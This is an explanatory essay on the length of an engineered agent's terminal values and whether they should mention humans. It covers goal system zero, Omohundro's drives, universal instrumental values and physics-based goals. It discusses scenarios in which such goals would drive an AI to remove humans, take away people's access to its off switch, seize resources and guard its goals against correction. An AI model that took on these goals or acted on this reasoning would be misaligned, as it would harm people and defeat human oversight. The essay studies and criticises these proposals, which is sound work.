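# Should an engineered intelligence's terminal values be small and simple, and should they refer to humans at all?

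## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. Its terminal values, or terminal goals, are the things it pursues for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Human terminal values came from evolution and upbringing, and nobody chose them. An engineered agent gets its terminal values, by intention or by accident, from the people who build it, and those people can ask beforehand what the values ought to be.

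They face two questions. One is how long the description of the terminal values may be: a single rule, say, or something closer to an encyclopaedia. The other is whether that description should mention human beings at all, be it their welfare, their wishes or their continued existence. It is easy to run the two together, because the usual reason for wanting a long goal is to fit human life into it, and the best-known short goals (make as many paperclips as possible) have no place for people. But an answer to one does not settle the other, and every combination has an example:

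| | Does not mention humans | Mentions humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Compute the digits of pi | Do what people would want on reflection |
| **Long** | Everything that some alien species values, item by item | Everything that human beings value, item by item |

The pi goal comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where the philosopher Bostrom uses it to show how different an artificial agent's motives could be from a person's. A list of human goods might start with William Frankena's, which Yudkowsky, an early and prolific writer on the goals of advanced AI, quotes in *Complexity of value*. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The list fits in a paragraph, but a machine would also need a definition of every entry, and Yudkowsky holds that no short rule could replace the list and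 its definitions (the thesis of complexity of value). Bostrom supposes that an evolved alien species might have motives to do with food, temperature, injury, predators and offspring, and, if it were social, with loyalty to the group and resentment of free-riders. A full list of the aliens' values could be as long as the human one and never refer to humans.

The goal "do what people would want on reflection" is seven words long, but it relies on a reader who already knows what people are. How many bits a machine would need to specify the same goal is disputed, so the table sorts goals only by their length in English.

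A goal refers to humans if they, or facts about them, are part of what makes one outcome better than another. An agent whose goal is to compute pi may affect people a great deal, and may have to learn a great deal about them to get electricity, but its goal still doesn't refer to them.

### Terminal values, instrumental values and utility functions

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, explains the difference between ends and means with the example of a brother who wants to give his sick sister penicillin and wants her to live. English uses "want" for both, but if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would stop wanting to give it and would still want her to live. Her life is a terminal value for him. The penicillin has instrumental value because he wants it for what he expects it to help achieve.

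The distinction becomes exact once the agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can. In Yudkowsky's example the outcome "sister lives" gets 1 and "sister dies" gets 0. The agent's beliefs are a separate matter: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the utility $U$ of each outcome $o$, weighted by how probable the action makes it:

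$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it scores 0.3, so the agent gives it. Penicillin appears nowhere in the utility function. All its value comes from the probabilities, and an agent with the same utility function but the opposite beliefs about the drug would withhold it.

The length of an agent's terminal values is therefore the length of its utility function alone. An agent built solely to maximise its genetic fitness would still eat, provided its beliefs connect food with offspring. Yudkowsky warns against supposing that its makers would have to add a separate value for eating. A very short goal can thus lead an agent to pursue many different things. But the utility function has to cover a lot, because an outcome in this scheme is a whole future. "The sister recovers and a black hole then swallows the Earth" is a single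 outcome and needs its own number.

Many systems contain no such function. Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that neural networks, genetic algorithms and human beings do not work by maximising one. He distinguishes a prescriptive use of the term, in which the program holds the function and acts on it, from a descriptive use, in which an observer writes the function down to summarise the agent's preferences formally. For agents in general he uses an informal test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The question of length makes sense in both uses, but for a neural network it concerns the shortest accurate summary of the system's goals, which nobody could find by looking up a line of code.

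### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's formulation, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (his name for a terminal value). It is the standard reason not to skip both questions and count on a sufficiently intelligent agent to work out good values for itself.

"Intelligence" here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and the defence of the thesis depends on this narrow meaning. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. That preference may be irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life around it. Bostrom argues similarly about moral truth. Even if there are moral facts, and even if anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to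 act on them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

This is a claim about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not make every goal equally easy to install. He thinks it would be easier to create an AI whose only goal is simple, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating decimals of pi, than one with a human-like set of values and dispositions. His remark concerns how hard a goal is to engineer, not whether it is worth having.

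Bostrom also adds the caveat that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because it would need memory to store them and processing power to apply them. Armstrong's version of the thesis has a similar restriction and covers only goals of "feasible complexity". An agent could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years every time it checked what its goal was. Bostrom adds that an agent may have reason to shorten its own goals. If part of its utility function takes a lot of memory or processing and is very unlikely ever to affect a decision, the agent can serve its remaining goals better by deleting that part. These limits depend on the hardware and are very high for a large machine.

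### Measuring the length of a goal

Counting words will not do, since the same goal can take ten words or a thousand. The usual measure is description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define as the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints a thing and then halts. In symbols, with $M$ a general-purpose computer and $l(p)$ the length of program $p$ in bits:

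$$K(x)=\min_{p}\{\,l(p):M(p)=x\,\}$$

The first million decimal digits of pi take more than three million bits to write out. But a few lines of code can generate the digits of pi indefinitely. To stop after the first million, the program only has to include the number one million, which takes about twenty bits.

If you toss a fair coin a million times and write down the results, the record is a million bits long. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than that will print it, and the program will have to contain the whole sequence, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit sequences. Grünwald and Vitányi show that, among all sequences of a given length, fewer than one in $2^k$ have a description more than $k$ bits shorter than the sequence itself. The chance of saving more than twenty bits on the million tosses is therefore below one in a million.

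Suppose, though, that a file of the same tosses is already on the computer. Then a very short program can print the tosses by copying the file, however long the file is. The conditional description length $K(x\mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. If the input is a disk with a million files on it, the program must also specify the number of the right file, which adds about twenty bits. If one toss in a hundred is recorded wrong, at random, the program must also contain the corrections. By Grünwald and Vitányi's formula for biased coins, these take about 81,000 bits, which is far less than a million but far more than copying alone requires.

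*Information is complexity*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, rules out saving a string under the name "s" and then claiming that "print s" is its shortest program. This is cheating for plain description length, because the saved copy holds all the information, but it is legitimate for conditional description length if everyone agrees that the file was already there. So any claim about how much information it takes to specify something depends on what the claimant assumes is already available. Describing human beings to a machine that starts from nothing might take a great deal of information, but much less if the machine's world model (its internal representation of how the world is and how it changes) already includes people.

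The number of bits also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A Java program can run on a LISP system with the help of a compiler, so the shortest LISP description is never longer than the shortest Java description plus the compiler, and the same holds in reverse. The constant does not grow with the thing described. It hardly matters for a million coin tosses, but it matters a lot for a goal of a few hundred bits, because the compiler may well be longer than the goal. Grünwald and Vitányi say that an exact figure for a single object does not mean very much. A designer could even invent a language in which "happiness" is a basic command, which would shorten the goal to one word by moving the information into the language.

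Grünwald and Vitányi prove that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its description length. Compression software such as gzip gives only an upper bound. In a dispute about goals, finding a short program therefore proves that a short description exists, but searching for one and failing shows very little.

Finally, description length ignores running time. A program that computes a quadrillion digits of pi is almost as short as one that computes a million, though it takes far more work to run. Yudkowsky gives an extreme case, a machine with perhaps a hundred internal states that finds the right values by re-running evolutionary histories. It would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species until one turned out relatively similar to humanity. Its description would be tiny, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and Yudkowsky objects on moral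 grounds to what it would do to the minds it created.

### Direct and indirect specification

A designer who has settled on some values can get them into a goal in two ways. Direct specification means writing the content of the values into the goal itself. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses happiness as an example. Programming languages have no such term, and defining it as enjoyment or fulfilment does not help, since those words need definitions too. The definitions have to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Indirect specification means writing into the goal only where to find the values and how to extract them. The entry *Indirect normativity* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the example of a goal that refers to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Just as a program that copies a file can be far shorter than the file,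 an indirect goal can be far shorter than the values it refers to. This works only if the values, or enough evidence to reconstruct them, exist somewhere the agent can access, and the designer can specify precisely where. Yudkowsky states the complexity of value as the claim that there is no simple and "non-meta" solution to an AI's preferences, and the qualification "non-meta" leaves room for indirect goals.

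Whether a goal is specified directly or indirectly is separate from whether it mentions humans. The pi goal and a written-out list of human goods are both direct, while "do what people would want on reflection" is indirect. A designer could also write "do what that alien species would want on reflection", which is short and indirect but doesn't mention humans.

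## The argument for a small goal that does not mention humans

Goals such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay leave people out because philosophers invented them to illustrate how strange a goal could be. There is also a serious argument for leaving people out on purpose. It starts from engineering caution, and in its strongest form it has six premises:

1. The terminal values of a sufficiently powerful agent will shape everything that comes after it, and nobody will be able to correct them later.
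2. Its designers must therefore be able to check the whole statement of those values, and the agent must keep them intact whenever it rewrites itself. Both are feasible only if the statement is compact.
3. An exact specification of a human being, or of what human beings want, is very long.
4. So an exact reference to humans may not fit into the goal.
5. An inexact reference to humans is worse than none.
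6. Some compact goal that never mentions humans is worth pursuing for its own sake.

Therefore the designers should give the agent a goal of that kind.

Everything up to and including the claim that humans may not fit is a matter of fact or engineering. Someone who cares only about people could accept all of it, and would probably conclude that nobody should build the machine yet. Getting from "humans may not fit" to "leave them out and go ahead" requires two further premises, both at least partly ethical. The premise about inexact references is partly a prediction that a machine serving a botched definition of "human" might fill the world with things that meet the definition and live wretchedly, and partly a judgement that this would be worse than a world with nobody in it. The claim that some other goal is worth pursuing for its own sake is entirely ethical.

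Richard Hollerith, the best-known defender of such a goal, argued for it in comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were then writing. He seems to have considered early on that the choice would be permanent. In August 2007, readers of the economics site Econlib (2007) argued over a comment that one of them attributed to him. The commenter tells the leader of an AI project that success would impose decisions on the entire future light cone (every place and time that anything done now could affect) with the "unbendable and irreversible character" of physical law. Another reader expected the project to fail, but agreed that humans could not undo the creation of a self-improving superintelligence without its consent. If designers could build a powerful agent that let people correct its goals afterwards, the argument would lose its first premise and much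 of its urgency.

Designers are more likely to get every clause of a goal right if there are fewer clauses to check. If a goal has 100 clauses and its designers get each one right with probability 0.999, the chance that they get them all right is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 per cent. With 10,000 clauses, it falls to about one in 22,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the result. Length is much less of a worry if a goal with a few mistakes would still turn out fairly well.

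An agent that rewrites its planning code can carry a long goal across unchanged, because a computer can copy a billion-bit file and confirm that the copy is exact. Self-modification is therefore a weaker reason for compactness than it looks. Preserving a goal is harder when the agent revises its world model. A goal about humans might be written in terms of bodies and cells, and an agent that comes to describe the world in other terms has to translate it. Any term could be mistranslated, but some are much harder to translate than others, and the one word "intelligence" could cause more trouble than fifty words for chemical elements.

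### Occam's razor for values

Hollerith bases his own case for compactness on Occam's razor, the principle that a simple system of beliefs is preferable to a complex one if everything else is equal. He applies it to beliefs about what is good as well as beliefs about what is true, so his case does not depend on how hard a long goal is to check. An agent's factual beliefs rightly grow more complicated as it gathers evidence, but Hollerith thinks nothing counts as evidence for or against a value, so a system of values should not grow in the same way. He reported that he had very few terminal values. Friendship, love, pleasure, health, justice and his own survival mattered to him only as means, and he knew he would lose friends by saying so.

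He also had an explanation for why most people prefer a longer list of terminal values. If a man refuses to eat meat because he won't take part in exploiting farm animals, prospective friends may reason that anyone so scrupulous about animals he has never seen will treat his friends well too. People therefore trust those who profess many terminal values, and rarely ask them to explain the contradictions among those values. Advertisers use the same tendency when they portray a company's employees as caring about great-tasting beer for its own sake.

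This might explain some of the appeal of a long list, but a value can be good even if people have a self-serving reason to profess it. The more serious objection is to the razor itself, which makes sense for factual beliefs because each unnecessary assumption is another chance to be wrong. If no evidence bears on values, it is unclear what an extra value could be wrong about. Hollerith could reply that an extra value is unsupported, and that one should hold as few unsupported things as possible. But by that standard the best system has no values, and an agent with no values has no reason to do anything. The razor can at most decide between sets of values that are otherwise equally good, and people who value friendship for its own sake will deny that a set without it is equally good.

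### Goal system zero

Hollerith called his proposal goal system zero. He introduced it with two agents, one of which wants as many novel experiences as possible in the regions it controls, while the other wants as many gold atoms as possible. Their final aims have nothing in common, but Hollerith argued that their opening moves would be the same:

1. Secure an adequate supply of electricity and whatever else the agent needs to keep functioning.
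2. Get control over its own intelligence, which probably means learning to rewrite its own source code reliably.
3. Survey the other optimising processes in the vicinity, work out their goals and how far those clash with its own, assess how well they could compete, and negotiate when possible to avoid outcomes that leave both sides worse off.
4. Make sure that its model of reality is accurate, then extend it to more distant matters, such as the laws of physics in extreme gravity or whether the fundamental constants are the same ten billion light years away.

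Which of these the agent works on first depends on its circumstances. Goal system zero is the single instruction that everyone should pursue these common means as ends in themselves. In Hollerith's fuller wording, everyone should do their best to maximise the ability of whatever space, time, matter and energy they control to secure what it needs, gain control over its own intelligence, and so on down the list.

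The instruction is for everyone, so it is an ethic for people as well as a design for machines. The goal is to strengthen a region of matter and energy, whatever lives or runs there, and its description mentions no species. An agent also pursues each item differently when it is an end rather than a means. An agent whose goal is to make gold needs only as much electricity as its gold-making can use. An agent with goal system zero has no such stopping point, because a more reliable supply is always better. Similarly, the gold-maker can stop studying the physics of extreme gravity once further results would not help it make gold, whereas Hollerith's agent would continue.

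A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's essays passed on a shorter version from a page about the system. It begins with increasing the security and robustness of "the goal-implementing process", which would probably involve sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and developing the ability to perform vast computations. The next step is to refine the model of reality available to that process, chiefly through physics and cosmology. The goal being implemented seems to be this very one, so that the process exists to secure and inform itself. Though circular, the goal still distinguishes between outcomes, because a process that has spread across many star systems and knows a lot of physics is in a quite different state from one that has done neither, and an agent could prefer the first.

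Hollerith admitted that he might have confused people by mixing the definition of the goal with arguments for it. To show that the idea was intelligible, he pointed out that Michael Vassar, who probably disagreed with it, had successfully restated it in his own words.

His reasons for holding it are less clear. He said he did not think that the usefulness of these means to almost every agent was a good reason to value them for their own sake. The list was the shortest explanation of the goal that he knew, and he had not said in that discussion what convinced him most. Elsewhere he wrote that what matters is the state in which reality "ends up", that the subjective experiences of the agents in it do not matter in themselves, and that the greatest evil is the squandering of potential. These claims are starting points, so they give a reader who thinks only experience has value no reason to change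 her mind.

A comment under *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* adds a condition about time. The comment is probably also Hollerith's, since a later reply addresses its author as Richard. Another reader had complained that a terminal value seems to involve the whole endless future, so one never finishes working out what one wants. The commenter agreed that this was a real problem and responded by pushing his terminal values indefinitely far into the future, so that only causal chains of indefinite length have intrinsic importance. A kindness whose effects die out after a century would then have no intrinsic importance. In a later discussion, someone who is apparently Hollerith said instead that he cared only about effects that do not themselves cause anything further. The two versions do not obviously agree, because an endless chain of causes has no last effect.

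It is still unclear how short the goal is. It can be stated in a few lines of English, but "intelligence", "control", "optimising process" and "accurate model" all need definitions that a machine could apply, just as "happiness" does in Bostrom's example of direct specification. These terms may have mathematical definitions much shorter than any definition of a human being. Until someone writes those definitions down, the claim that goal system zero is compact rests only on its short English wording.

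### Omohundro's drives and Roko's universal instrumental values

Like Hollerith, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro noticed that very different goals call for the same means. In a paper posted in November 2007 on what he called the basic AI drives, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, behave rationally, preserve their utility functions, protect themselves and acquire resources. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it. For example, a sufficiently advanced chess program would try to get more computing power because that would help it win.

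Omohundro offered this prediction about agents as a warning that designers must take care to prevent harmful behaviour. Roko, a blogger and regular commenter on Overcoming Bias, took a similar list and proposed that people should adopt its contents as terminal values. His "universal instrumental values" are the things that nearly every agent would do as a means to its ends, whatever those ends were. He thought that adopting them would make morality more objective. What almost any agent needs seems to depend only on how the world works, whereas a list of human goods reflects the tastes of one species.

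Omohundro, Roko and Hollerith made different claims, although their lists overlap and readers often treated their proposals as one idea. Omohundro predicted that agents will seek these means but did not recommend valuing them as ends. Roko did recommend it, because nearly all agents seek them. Hollerith recommended much the same ends but rejected Roko's reason. *Paperclips can't fight back*, a more recent post, connects the ambition to spread intelligence through the universe, which people often propose as an ultimate goal, with the tendency of different goals to call for the same means.

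A commenter called Carl raised two difficulties, and put the first to Roko. Suppose that one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants resources for itself and for agents who share its aims, and would rather the other had none. "Acquire resources" is therefore good advice for both agents, but it isn't a purpose they share. Roko replied that he had been ambiguous and meant only that a very large set of agents, each considered in isolation, would end up with the same notion of the right thing to do. That is a much weaker kind of agreement, because agents can have the same notion of what to do and still be in conflict, like two thieves after the same painting.

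Carl's other objection, to goal system zero, was that nearly every agent has reason to preserve its own goals, so avoiding conversion to goal system zero is itself a nearly universal instrumental value. Hollerith answered that the same was true of almost every other goal system, including Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. He also doubted that a goal deserved loyalty just because it could easily be lost. This answer works as a defence of his own position, because he never said that instrumental values were good because agents seek them. Roko did say so, which makes the objection far more awkward for him. If he promotes everything that nearly all agents seek, he has to promote the preservation of their terminal values, but he was asking people to change theirs.

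### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in *Invisible Frameworks*, published on 22 August 2008. He first questions the word "universal". Whatever action Roko picks, there is a possible mind whose utility function forbids it, such as one whose only goal is not to press green buttons. Yudkowsky gives this objection little weight, because Roko could settle for a large majority of possible minds. Roko would have to say how much each mind counts, but could then probably find buttons that most of them would press, such as one that delivers free energy.

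He next asks what it would be like to live by such values. Driving a car is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties and manufacturing more cars, and every intelligent agent will find it useful to travel. Someone who made driving a terminal value would drive around without a destination. This builds on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, where Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as a shortcut in calculation that one should drop as soon as it stops leading to the end. A person who wants to drive to the supermarket has to get into the car, but would not tear off the door with a steam shovel or stand around opening car doors all day. Valuing the means for its own sake, in addition to the end it serves, counts the same value twice.

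Yudkowsky suspects that Roko overlooked cars because he thought only of means that people find attractive, such as "creativity". Roko had not written down beforehand a rule that included creativity and excluded driving. If he rejects driving because it feels wrong as an ultimate purpose, he is already using human taste to choose his values, which is what the scheme was supposed to avoid.

The rest of the essay is about objectivity. Yudkowsky grants that Roko's standard is objective in the sense that "How many agents do this?" has one answer, whoever asks it, once someone has fixed how to weigh the possible minds and how to divide behaviour into kinds. But "How much health is there in this region?" also has one answer once "health" is precisely defined, and so do questions about the other goods on William Frankena's list. Roko needed a sense in which his values are objective and human ones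 are not. The natural candidate is that his argument would convince anyone, but it would not. A machine that wants only paperclips has no reason to start valuing travel for its own sake when told that most agents find it useful. The great majority of possible minds would be just as unmoved.

Yudkowsky's explanation for why the proposal seemed less arbitrary to Roko than a list of human goods is that Roko judged every value by whether it was universal and never questioned that test. He compares Roko with the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only that each of their heaps contains a prime number of pebbles. To a Pebblesorter, "13 and 7!" is a decisive argument against a heap of 91, and its correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion, since 13 times 7 is 91. Roko would see that the Pebblesorter had never asked why a heap should be prime, but he did not think to ask why a value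 should be universal, because to him that was what a good reason looked like. Yudkowsky also compares this to formal arithmetic, where a proof relies on the usual axioms at every step without discussing them, and one has to step outside the system to examine the axioms themselves.

On this account, every change of values depends on some standard the person already has. One such standard is the preference for universal principles, which Yudkowsky thinks humans have because of how they evolved. He does not call it illegitimate, but if a person may rely on that instinct when choosing values, he sees no reason why she may not also rely on the instinct that makes health or happiness seem good.

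This seems decisive as an answer to Roko, whose only argument for his values was that they are less arbitrary than human ones, and who had no neutral standard by which to show it. But someone who values the growth of knowledge or power for its own sake is not necessarily mistaken, and by Yudkowsky's own reasoning could be perfectly consistent. Hollerith's position is different because he appealed to simplicity rather than to what most agents do, though one can ask why a value should be simple just as one can ask why it should be universal. The engineering premises are unaffected, because if a long goal really is impossible to check, that remains true whatever anyone believes about the foundations of ethics.

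### What the defenders answered, and how it ended

Roko first replied, in the comments on the essay, that Yudkowsky had set an impossible test. He reconstructed the argument as follows: a moral theory is objectively right only if every possible computing machine agrees with it; there is a machine that answers "I disagree" to everything; so no theory is objectively right. Roko rejected the first premise. He thought other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", pick out certain systems of value as special, and suggested calling these systems "objectively canonical" instead of right. His complaint about the test is fair, because a machine that disagrees with everything also disagrees with arithmetic. But it doesn't explain why anyone should adopt a value because it is canonical.

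Another commenter tried to repair the proposal by making it refer to itself. Under his principle Q, something is moral if a large majority of the agents who accept Q consider it moral. Arguments based on Q would then convince everyone who accepts it, so those agents could not keep disagreeing. But he recognized that if most of them happened to approve of torture, Q would reinforce that belief, and nothing in the principle would ever change it.

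A third commenter, who found Hollerith's system very interesting, hoped and expected that a sentient AI able to modify itself would see that its other goals were arbitrary, much as Buddhist meditators learn to see through their desires, and would rapidly converge on something like goal system zero. Others replied with Omohundro's point that an agent has strong reasons to protect its goals, because a future self with different goals would no longer serve the present ones. The orthogonality thesis also counts against this view.

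In a later discussion, a reader offered what may be the best defence of turning means into ends. People came to want most of the things they instinctively value for their own sake, including food, sexual pleasure, good health and social status, because these helped their ancestors reproduce. Few people regard the result as a lost purpose. But explaining how these values arose does not justify adopting new ones. People's reason for valuing food is not that it once served reproduction, and they would need some other reason to start valuing electricity.

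Roko had never proposed building his values into a machine. He told the other commenters that basing an AI's goals on a new philosophical idea would be "far too dangerous", and that its designers should concentrate on encoding the values people already have. He was interested in universal instrumental values as a way of making transhumanist philosophy precise. After thinking it over for a long time, he said that Yudkowsky's criticism was largely correct. He now agreed that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, and that "objective morality" is nonsense. He thought the notion of an objectively canonical system could probably be saved, but he no longer saw why anyone should care about it, and remarked that Hollerith apparently still did.

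Hollerith answered with two posts on his blog, one about goal system zero and the other about how it would treat rival goal systems. He pointed out that he had been thinking about this kind of goal for longer than Roko had. His commitment does not seem to have lasted. In a later comment that is almost certainly his, the writer says that a former version of himself valued his own life only for its usefulness to the goal, during "my period of loyalty to goal system zero".

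## Goals defined by physics, complexity or knowledge, and what they would do to people

Nobody turned goal system zero into a definition that a machine could apply. Other short goals that don't refer to people have been defined, some mathematically, so we can ask which world would score highest on each and whether anyone would be alive in it.

### Quantities from physics

The best argument for defining an AI's goal in physical terms is that an AI that keeps learning may discover that a goal defined in other terms refers to nothing. Tegmark (2014), a physicist, makes this argument in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, though he doubts that any physically defined goal would be good for people. He imagines a machine told to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Once it understands human beings completely in scientific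 terms, it concludes that they have no souls, so nothing it does can count as success. Tegmark thinks "maximise the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way. He traces words like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" to the evolution of one species, and sees no guarantee that a superintelligence could define them rigorously.

Tegmark argues that goals expressed purely in physical quantities are the only currently programmable ones guaranteed to stay well defined as the machine becomes more intelligent. "Guaranteed" seems too strong, because physicists have abandoned some of their own concepts, such as the ether, which a Victorian engineer might have used to define a goal. Still, the concept of energy has held up better than that of the soul. Tegmark lists several quantities that look definable in terms of how particles are arranged. He describes the world that maximizing entropy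 would produce, and the other worlds in the table are inferences from the definitions.

| Quantity to maximise | A world with a very high score |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Matter spread out evenly, with nothing changing |
| The share of all matter in the form of one organism, such as *E. coli* | As much matter as possible turned into bacteria |
| The AI's ability to predict the future | A world in which little happens that is hard to predict |
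| The computational capacity of the universe | Matter everywhere rebuilt as computers |
| The amount of consciousness, measured as "integrated information" | Whatever structure yields the most integrated information |

Tegmark suggests humans as an alternative to *E. coli*. That goal would refer to humans, but it would reward the quantity of human bodies, conscious or not. He is more sympathetic to consciousness as a goal, because on most reasonable definitions of meaning, a universe without consciousness has none. But he asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than 9 billion happy ones.

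He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. Humans are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could do better by eliminating them. For each quantity in the table, some arrangement of the atoms in a human body contributes the most, and that arrangement is extremely unlikely to be a living person. An agent would therefore rearrange those atoms even if it disliked no one, provided it kept improving its score however high the score already was.

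### Freedom of action

One item on Tegmark's list deserves separate treatment because it sounds much more humane. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer linked intelligent behaviour to keeping many futures open. Tegmark describes their "causal entropy" as a proxy for future opportunities. For a system in state $X$ and a time horizon $\tau$, they define it as

$$S_c(X,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln\Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

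The integral covers every path $x(t)$ that the system could take between now and $\tau$. $\Pr$ is the probability of a path given where the system starts, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units. If there are $N$ possible paths and all are equally likely, the formula reduces to $k_B\ln N$. In units of $k_B$, a position with 100 such paths ahead of it scores 4.6, and a position with ten scores 2.3. Wissner-Gross and Freer then add a force that pushes the system towards states with more causal entropy, with $T_c$ setting its strength:

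$$F(X_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}$$

In their simulations, this force moved a particle to the middle of its box. It also made a cart swing a hanging pole upright and balance it, since an upright pole can easily reach many other positions. They presented this as a physical account of intelligent behaviour. Maximising $S_c$ becomes a terminal value only if a designer builds an agent to do so for its own sake.

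Such an agent would want much the same things as Hollerith's, because energy, knowledge and security all keep futures open. What happens to people depends on whose futures the formula counts. If it counts the agent's own, a person with access to the off switch could end nearly all of them at once. The agent would have reason to remove that access, and to take over the land and energy that people use. If the formula counts people's futures, the agent might well protect people, but then the goal refers to humans and has to define them. The designer also has to decide which variables describe a path. If every molecule counts, a cloud of hot gas has an enormous number of different futures.

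Yudkowsky's objection to driving without a destination also applies to treating options as an end. Using one option often closes others, so an agent that cared only about keeping options open would hesitate to use any. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a small model to show that a slight error in the reward can make an agent get stuck like this. The agent can stay at an instrumental goal or go on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. Suppose the terminal goal gives a reward of 100 and each visit, including the time afterwards, takes 10,000 steps, an average of 0.01 per step. If the designers mistakenly attach a reward of just 0.02 per step to the instrumental goal, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there permanently.

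### Organised complexity

The proposal closest to ordinary morality is to value things for the work that went into them. In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could apply, whether a person, a robot or an extraterrestrial, and they base it on the intrinsic value of organised complexity.

Description length would be a poor measure of this, because a record of random coin tosses would score highest. Vidal and Delahaye instead use logical depth, which the computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. They define the logical depth of a string $s$ as the time that the shortest program for $s$ takes to print it:

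$$LD(s)=\text{running time of } s^{*},\qquad s^{*}=\text{the shortest program that prints } s$$

A long row of zeros is shallow because its shortest program is simple and fast. A random string is shallow too, because its shortest program just contains the string and copies it out. The first million digits of pi are deep because their shortest program is short but needs a lot of calculation. Bennett's definition also allows programs slightly longer than the shortest, so that depth does not change wildly when one extra bit makes a program much faster. Bennett also proved a "slow growth law", which Vidal and Delahaye take to mean that deep objects cannot appear suddenly. In their view, living things, symphonies and scientific theories all have value because each needed a long history of something like computation.

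They derive three imperatives:

1. Preserve existing organised complexity.
2. Augment it.
3. Recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it.

In their example of recursive promotion, a mathematician proves a theorem. Writing a book about it makes the theorem less likely to disappear, founding a library protects the book, and helping a government collect taxes for libraries protects the library.

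Vidal and Delahaye hold that this ethics protects people. They argue that each human being is a unique product of genes, learning and experience, whose logical depth is clearly very high, though nobody can measure it. Killing a person is therefore bad, and so is anything that damages a person's structural richness. Endangered species get special protection because their complexity could not be recovered once lost. Applied strictly, the theory also seems to make a genius worth more than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye avoid this by recommending equal rights for everyone as the solution most compatible with democracy and "global social efficiency". This argument depends on equality being useful to human societies, so a machine that does not need those societies could ignore it.

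Showing that people score well does not show that they would exist in the highest-scoring world. Vidal and Delahaye themselves give the digits of pi as an example of depth, and computing more digits takes longer. An agent that maximised depth could therefore raise its score by printing digits of pi, like the agent in Bostrom's example. Pi may not be the best choice, but many other short programs run for a very long time and print a structured result. A machine with enough matter could run them until their output was far deeper than anything on Earth.

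Copies make things worse for people. Two identical books are worth little more than one if the aim is to augment organised complexity as a whole:

$$LD(C_1+C_2)\approx LD(C_1)$$

Vidal and Delahaye conclude that destroying a redundant copy barely reduces the total. But a sufficiently exact record of a person would be about as deep as the person. Once a machine had stored one, keeping the person alive would add almost nothing to the total except any new complexity they might create, and the machine could probably create more with the same resources.

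They do mention other ways to distribute complexity among the components of the universe: maximising the sum of the components' depths, the depth of the shallowest, the depth of the deepest, or the product of all the depths. Maximising the depth of the shallowest would protect people well if each person were a component. But the components could equally be countries or galaxies, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer people. To protect people this way, the designer has to specify that the components are human beings, which puts humans back into the goal.

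Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that no algorithm can compute logical depth in general, and they hope for usable approximations. An approximation may be good enough for a person comparing two conservation projects, but a powerful optimiser would search for whatever scores highest on it, including objects whose depth it badly overestimates.

### Curiosity and truth-seeking

Elon Musk has popularised the idea that an advanced AI should above all want to know things. When he launched his company xAI, Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted to build a good artificial general intelligence "with the overarching purpose of just trying to understand the universe". In a later post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator*, he said the goals of the company's chatbot, Grok, were eternal curiosity about "the deeper truth" and an appreciation of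 beauty. He argued publicly in 2023 that such a system would be safe because it would want to keep humanity, since humanity is much more interesting than its absence.

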